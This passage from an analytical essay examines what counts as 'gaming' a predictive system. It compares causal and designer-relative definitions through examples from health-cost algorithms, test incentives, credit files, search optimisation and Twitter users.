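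A magazine might change its formula for other reasons, such as to avoid ridicule. But its readers presumably want to know which schools are good, and this further target seems to best explain why they object to the temporary jobs.

### Intelligence as a test score

It is less clear whether a score on an intelligence test measures anything that exists apart from the test. Operationalism, which the physicist Percy Bridgman set out in 1927, holds that the meaning of a concept is the set of operations we use to measure it. This implies that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure, so anyone who memorised the answers to a test would become more intelligent.

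An operationalist can reply that the operations include giving the test to people who haven't seen the answers, so the person who memorised them broke the rules. But this reply doesn't cover someone who spends weeks practising similar puzzles, if the test's instructions allow it.

Suppose the practice raises her score by 10 points on tests that use such puzzles but doesn't change her score on other intelligence tests. The natural conclusion is that she has learned a trick. But an operationalist holds that each test defines its own kind of intelligence, and so can only say that she has more of one kind and the same amount of another.

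Borsboom and colleagues show the problems with defining a concept by the way it is measured. Suppose a test has three questions, a, b and c. Questions a and b together would define one concept, and b and c another, so we couldn't say that all three questions measure the same thing. Adaptive tests, which choose different questions for different people, would make no sense as measurements of a single ability. We also couldn't be wrong to conclude from test scores that John is more intelligent than Jane, although test theory includes methods for calculating how likely such mistakes are.

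These are good reasons to reject operationalism about tests that people use in this way, but they don't show that a single thing called intelligence exists. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration in which coin tosses, treated as answers to test questions, fitted a standard model of test scores perfectly. A model that assumes a hidden ability can fit the data even when there is no such ability. If there is none, we can't say that a person who practises puzzles gamed the test by raising her score without raising her ability. We would need some other target, such as how well she will do at work, to say that she gamed it.

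Even if intelligence exists, the usual evidence for it may not support the counterfactuals that the causal account needs. Standard models compare different people at one point in time. Borsboom and colleagues argue that such comparisons can support the claim that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their scores. They argue that the comparisons do not support the claim that a particular person's intelligence causes her own score, because a model that fits a population need not fit any one person in it.

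They contrast this with height. If Einstein had worn platform shoes, he could have reached the same shelves as a taller man, so we can infer from differences between people what would happen if one person changed. Nobody has shown that the same is true of intelligence. To find out whether practising puzzles makes someone more intelligent or only better at puzzles, researchers would have to follow people as they practise and see what else improves.

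### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

The outcome that a classifier learns to predict, usually called its label, may also be a measure of something else. A magazine's formula is public, but people can easily forget that a label may be such a measure once it is a column in a dataset.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much their care would cost. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those given extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The error arose without any gaming,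 because the software predicted the wrong outcome from the start.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, offer a way to look for such errors. They ask whether a measure has construct validity, which means that it captures the thing it is supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) notes that they treat this as a matter of degree and as dependent on context. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) summarises their seven components. Applied to cost as a measure of health need, they might look like this:

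| Component | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, because sick people usually cost more |
| Content validity | Does it cover everything relevant? | No, because untreated illness costs nothing |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Only partly, because patients who cost the same can differ in how sick they are |
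| Discriminant validity | What else does it pick up? | Access to care, and prices |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that we can observe? | Probably, for example later hospital stays |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what we already know? | Not always, because it makes people with poor access to care look healthy |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | People who already get too little care get less help |

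Cost looks plausible and probably predicts some things well, so a designer who stopped at those two checks would miss the problem.

A wrong label causes further trouble once people adapt. Suppose an insurer pays clinics a bonus for keeping patients healthy, and records a patient as healthy if her care costs less than 2,000 a year. One clinic offers fewer appointments. Another looks for illnesses that have gone untreated and treats them. With 100 patients at each clinic, the results might be:

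| | Change in patients recorded as healthy | Change in patients who are healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic that cuts appointments | +20 | −5 |
| Clinic that treats neglected illness | −10 | +15 |

The first clinic has gamed the insurer. Its patients' health has got worse, but their outcomes as measured by the label have improved by 0.2 on average. The label also makes the second clinic look harmful, although it did what the insurer presumably wanted.

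More careful causal inference wouldn't fix this. Having fewer appointments does lower costs, so a correct causal diagram for the label has an arrow from appointments to the recorded outcome. A randomised trial that used the same label would confirm the effect. The insurer would be right about the effect on cost but would mistake it for an effect on health.

The software company could make the same mistake. Suppose it records an engineer's skill as the rating her manager gives her after a year, and a high count of open-source contributions impresses managers. Padding the count then raises the rating, even if it does nothing for her skill. The count is only a proxy for skill, but it is a cause of the recorded outcome. If the company used these ratings to decide who was qualified, and tried to give rejected applicants only advice that would make them qualified, it could end up advising them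 to pad their counts.

The company could check for this problem by giving some of its engineers a programming test and keeping the results from their managers. If engineers with more contributions get higher ratings than others with the same test result, the ratings may be measuring something other than skill. But the test is also just a measure, and the contributions might reflect a real skill that it doesn't cover.

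## Whether gaming depends on what the designer wants

An engineer at a software company might impress her manager by padding her contribution count. This counts as improvement if the company treats managers' ratings as the true outcome, but as gaming if it wants to predict skill. Because the company chooses the outcome, one might suspect that "gaming" just means whatever the designer doesn't want people to do.

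Under the causal definition, the designer names the true outcome, and cause and effect alone then determine whether an adaptation is gaming. Under the designer-relative definition, an adaptation is gaming if the designer doesn't want it. Miller and colleagues define gaming by its effects, but they note that people who call an adaptation good or bad usually mean good or bad for whoever operates the system.

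### Holding the designer to an outcome

Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, gave lawyers a causal definition of gaming before Miller and colleagues made one precise. Suppose an insurer estimates people's health from their food purchases and from a Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps. A customer who buys carrots without eating them and straps the Fitbit to his dog is gaming, because he changes the estimate but not his health, whereas a customer who starts to exercise and eat well changes both. Bambauer and Zarsky use the word neutrally and think people game for many reasons, some admirable.

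The causal definition has the advantage of constraining the designer too, by holding it to the outcome it named. Suppose a card company offers low interest rates to customers it expects to repay. One customer sets up automatic payments, which raises her chance of repaying. This saves the company 35 a year in expected losses but costs it 60 a year in late fees, so it would rather she hadn't. She has gamed the company under the designer-relative definition but improved under the causal one, because the company named repayment as its outcome. The company could name profit instead, but then it would have to admit that it is looking for customers who pay late.

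Outsiders can also test a causal claim. Institutions often argue that they must keep their rules secret because people would otherwise game them. Bambauer and Zarsky mention a study in which researchers asked for information about state-run algorithms in the United States and were refused several times, sometimes because officials feared gaming. Cofone and Strandburg (2019) reply in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that people can game such rules only in a narrow range of situations, even when institutions disclose a lot. They identify those situations by asking how closely a rule's proxies are tied to the factors that would ideally decide the matter, and how easily people can alter the proxies. If gaming were whatever an institution disliked, nobody could dispute its claim that disclosure would lead to gaming.

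The designer-relative definition fits how people talk better than the causal definition does. The causal definition classes Spence's productive applicants as gaming when they go to a school that teaches them nothing, although the employer is glad to have the signal. It also counts some behavior that people object to as improvement. If a cycling team picks riders by predicting their race times, a rider who takes a banned drug counts as improving because the drug makes him faster, but the team can say that it never wanted riders to get faster that way.

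### A teacher who wants her students to study

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) let the designer decide which kinds of effort count as good. In their main example, a teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. A student can study, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score. Studying is then the slower way to raise either score.

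The teacher can still get students to study by choosing the right weights. If the test makes up a share w of the grade and the homework makes up the rest, an hour adds

- 2 points to the grade if the student studies
- 3w points if she cheats on the test
- 3(1 − w) points if she copies her homework.

Studying is best whenever w lies between one third and two thirds, because it raises both scores at once.

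If cheating and copying added 5 points an hour, no weights would work. A student could replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same two scores, and have 12 minutes left over. In general, the teacher can get students to spend all their time studying only if

(study's effect on test ÷ cheating's effect on test) + (study's effect on homework ÷ copying's effect on homework) ≥ 1.

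The left side is 4/3 in the first case and 4/5 in the second. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a similar condition for any number of activities and scores. They also show that if some rule that rewards higher scores can produce a given mix of effort, a weighted sum of the scores can too.

The mathematics doesn't depend on studying being better than cheating. A teacher whose bonus depended on test scores, and who didn't care how students got them, could use the same theorem to make students do nothing but cheat, for example by setting w to 1. Miller and colleagues point out that knowing which effort leads to improvement is causal knowledge. A teacher needs that knowledge if she wants her students to learn, but not if she only wants to keep them busy.

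Designers may also disagree about what they want. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of high-stakes tests hope to see the first three, in which teachers work harder, work more effectively and teach more. The last is cheating. Reallocation, alignment and coaching fall in between, and a head teacher and a parent could easily judge them differently.

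Kleinberg and Raghavan also describe a case that neither definition handles well. Some child welfare agencies use a tool that estimates the risk to a child partly from the family's use of public services. The writer Virginia Eubanks argues that this could lead families to avoid food stamps and public housing to look less risky. An agency presumably doesn't want that, so the designer-relative definition counts it as gaming. The causal definition does too, because going without food stamps makes a family look safer without making its children safer. But most people would blame the tool, and Kleinberg and Raghavan say that such behaviour doesn't match the intuitive notion of gaming.

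### Diet and statins

Efthymiou and colleagues discuss an adaptation that works but that the designer would rather people didn't choose. Diet affects cholesterol, and cholesterol affects the risk of heart disease, so both are causal features. A patient can lower her cholesterol by eating better or by taking statins, but her doctor may prefer that she change her diet.

In their model, the designer divides features into those she wants people to change directly and those she doesn't. Let e again list a person's direct effort in each feature, and let e_D be the part that goes into the desirable ones. Her response is β-desirable if

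‖e_D‖ ≥ β‖e‖,

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. Someone who puts 4 units of effort into diet and 3 into medication has a total of 5 by this measure, so her response is β-desirable for any β up to 0.8. Equal effort on both would give 0.71, so β isn't simply the desirable share of her effort.

How desirable people's responses are depends heavily on the form of their costs. With a constant cost per unit, a person puts all her effort into one feature, as in the test-preparation example, so the largest β is normally either 0 or 1. If costs rise with the p-th power of effort, for some p above 1, she spreads her effort across features in proportion to

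(contribution / cost)^(1/(p − 1)).

With p = 2, doubling a feature's contribution doubles the effort she puts into it relative to the other features.

Efthymiou and colleagues apply this to eight causes of heart disease. They class changes to alcohol use, diet, exercise and smoking as desirable, and direct treatment of diabetes, high blood fats, high blood pressure and obesity as undesirable. The doctor can't observe habits reliably, so the rule gives weight only to the medical conditions. The table shows how much a unit of effort contributes to a patient's score when the rule uses a single condition. The last column applies their formula to a patient who knows the rule, with p = 2 and equal costs for all features.

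| Condition the rule checks | Alcohol | Diet | Exercise | Smoking | Direct treatment | Largest β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.79 |
| High blood fats | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.78 |
| High blood pressure | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Obesity | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

Patients therefore put a lot of effort into habits that the rule ignores, because these habits affect the conditions it checks. But if every unit of effort were equally hard, they would only treat the conditions directly, since 1 is the largest number in every row, and β would be 0. If changing diet then became a fifth easier than treatment, they would switch to diet completely, and β would be 1.

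β fell in simulations where patients were unsure how much weight the rule gave each condition. A habit affects several conditions at once, so its effect on the score is harder to predict than the effect of treating one condition.

Efthymiou and colleagues derived these figures from a survey that asked experts how likely each causal link was, so the 0.84 for diet reflects how strongly the experts agreed that diet matters, not how well diet works compared with drugs. They never call taking statins gaming. They say that changing a causal feature can be undesirable without being gaming, which suggests that "unwanted" and "gaming" have different meanings even in a model built around the designer's wishes.

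### Correcting a credit file

The causal definition has the opposite problem with a borrower who corrects a mistake in her credit file. Suppose borrowers with a default on file repay 60 per cent of the time, and those with a clean file 90 per cent. One borrower removes a default that belongs to a stranger with a similar name. Another really did default, and persuades a clerk to delete the entry.

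| | Bank's prediction | Actual chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a false default | 60% → 90% | 90% throughout |
| Removes a true default | 60% → 90% | 60% throughout |

Both borrowers raised their predicted chance of repaying by 30 points without changing their actual chance, so the causal definition counts both as gaming. But few people would say the first borrower gamed the bank. If a hundred people like her corrected their files, and the bank required a 75 per cent chance of repayment, it would go from wrongly rejecting 90 of them to making 10 loans that go bad.

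The designer-relative definition of gaming gives the right answer only when the designer wants what it should. It seems to do better when a borrower corrects an error in their credit file, because a bank usually wants accurate files. But suppose a credit bureau finds it cheaper to ignore complaints than to investigate them. The bureau doesn't want the correction, so the definition would count it as gaming, even though the borrower isn't gaming anyone.

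Bambauer and Zarsky explain that the American Fair Credit Reporting Act gives borrowers a limited right to correct their data, carefully designed to limit gaming and keep files accurate. They are more critical of the European right to be forgotten. A man in Spain won the right to have Google stop listing old news reports about debts he had since resolved. Bambauer and Zarsky call this a right to game, because the reports were true and readers could have given an old debt its proper weight. But if most readers would give the debt too much weight, hiding the reports might make their judgement of him more accurate.

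We could repair the causal definition by adding that gaming must move the prediction further from the person's actual chance of a good outcome. Of the two borrowers, only the second would then be gaming, and we wouldn't have to ask what anyone wants. Spence's productive applicants would no longer be gaming.

Accuracy can't be the only test, though. Suppose the borrower with the false default leaves it on her file and invents a higher income, which also raises the prediction to 90 per cent. The prediction is now correct, but because she lied. Bambauer and Zarsky describe a milder case, in which an applicant exploits loopholes in an evaluation. This doesn't make him more skilled, but his ingenuity may show that he was already more talented than similar applicants. Bambauer and Zarsky still call this gaming, although it makes the evaluation more accurate.

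### How much the choice of outcome settles

Some preferences about how people adapt are really preferences about outcomes. Efthymiou and colleagues mention that drugs can have significant side effects. Suppose a statin lowers a patient's heart risk by 4 points but has side effects as bad as 2 points of risk, while a better diet lowers the risk by 3 points and has no side effects. The statin is better for heart risk, but the diet is better for overall health. Once the doctor chooses overall health as the outcome, the ranking is a question of fact. The statin still counts as an improvement, but a smaller one than the diet.

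The cyclist's drug and the invented income are different, because people object to them even when the result is good. We could write the objection into the outcome, so that the cycling team predicts race times without drugs and the bank predicts repayment by people who told the truth. But the card company could do the same and say it wants to predict repayment by customers who also pay late fees. If designers can add such conditions after seeing how people respond, gaming again means whatever they dislike. So they should have to name the outcome, and any means they forbid, before people respond.

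Bambauer and Zarsky would still call the trick with the dog gaming if it made the owner marginally healthier, because the gain would be trivial compared with the rise in the estimate. A causal diagram doesn't show how small a gain must be to count as trivial, so that smaller judgement remains. An analyst can often avoid it by reporting the gain in the outcome as a share of the predicted gain, as with the hour of test preparation.

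So what counts as gaming depends on what the designer wants mostly through the choice of outcome. Most of the remaining dependence concerns which means people may use, and both the designer and other people have a say in that.

### Who decides which means are fair

Search engine companies come close to deciding alone what counts as gaming. Many businesses pay consultants for search engine optimisation, changing a website so that it ranks higher in search results. Google publishes guidelines on the methods it accepts and may penalise sites that go too far. Kozlowska (2021), in *Rethinking Gaming*, summarises Malte Ziewitz's fieldwork with such consultants in the United Kingdom. They had to work out for themselves how to stay on the right side of a shifting line between good and bad optimisation. Ziewitz notes in *Interrupting Platforms* that the industry now also tries to influence what appears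 in chatbots' answers.

Under the designer-relative definition, a website that uses a method Google has tolerated starts gaming when Google bans the method, even though the website hasn't changed. Consultants probably have to use the word this way, but this shift is a good reason to ask the causal question separately. A method that makes a site more useful to visitors is an improvement both before and after the ban, assuming the search engine is trying to predict usefulness.

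In other cases, the law overrides the designer. Lying on a tax return is illegal, whatever the tax office thinks of it. By contrast, American police may ask a driver for permission to search her car, but Bambauer and Zarsky explain that courts don't let them treat a refusal as grounds for suspicion, even if guilty people refuse more often. Two appeals courts have extended this to people who agree to a search and then call it off, perhaps because an officer is getting close to the hiding place. The police would like to count this as evidence, but the courts protect the person's freedom to refuse.

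Bambauer and Zarsky think lawmakers make such choices mostly by instinct and custom, and should say which values they put first. Gaming can give people some control over how others judge them, but it usually makes predictions less accurate and wastes effort. It also tends to favour wealthy and educated people, who can more easily find out how a rule works. Bambauer and Zarsky assume, without citing data, that people are more likely to call such behaviour cheating when someone of low status does it, and shrewd when someone of high status does.

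Burrell, Kahn and colleagues (2019) also study control in *When Users Control the Algorithms*. They collected 8,875 tweets that mentioned Twitter's algorithm and closely analysed 718 of them. Users tried to influence the algorithm to reach a wider audience, manage the boundaries of their communities, or resist what they saw as the platform's intrusions. Some of these efforts were unfair to other users, but many served a useful purpose. The study doesn't estimate how common each kind was. Burrell and colleagues argue that control over such systems matters for people's dignity, and that we need clearer definitions of when it is legitimate. They use "control" more broadly than "gaming", since it includes paying off debt to become more creditworthy.

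Suppose a Twitter user likes posts at random so that the platform can't work out her political views. This changes the platform's prediction without changing her views, and Twitter wants accurate data about its users because it depends on advertising. She is therefore gaming the platform under both definitions. Whether she is entitled to do so depends on whether Twitter has any right to know her political views, and we can't determine that from either definition of gaming.
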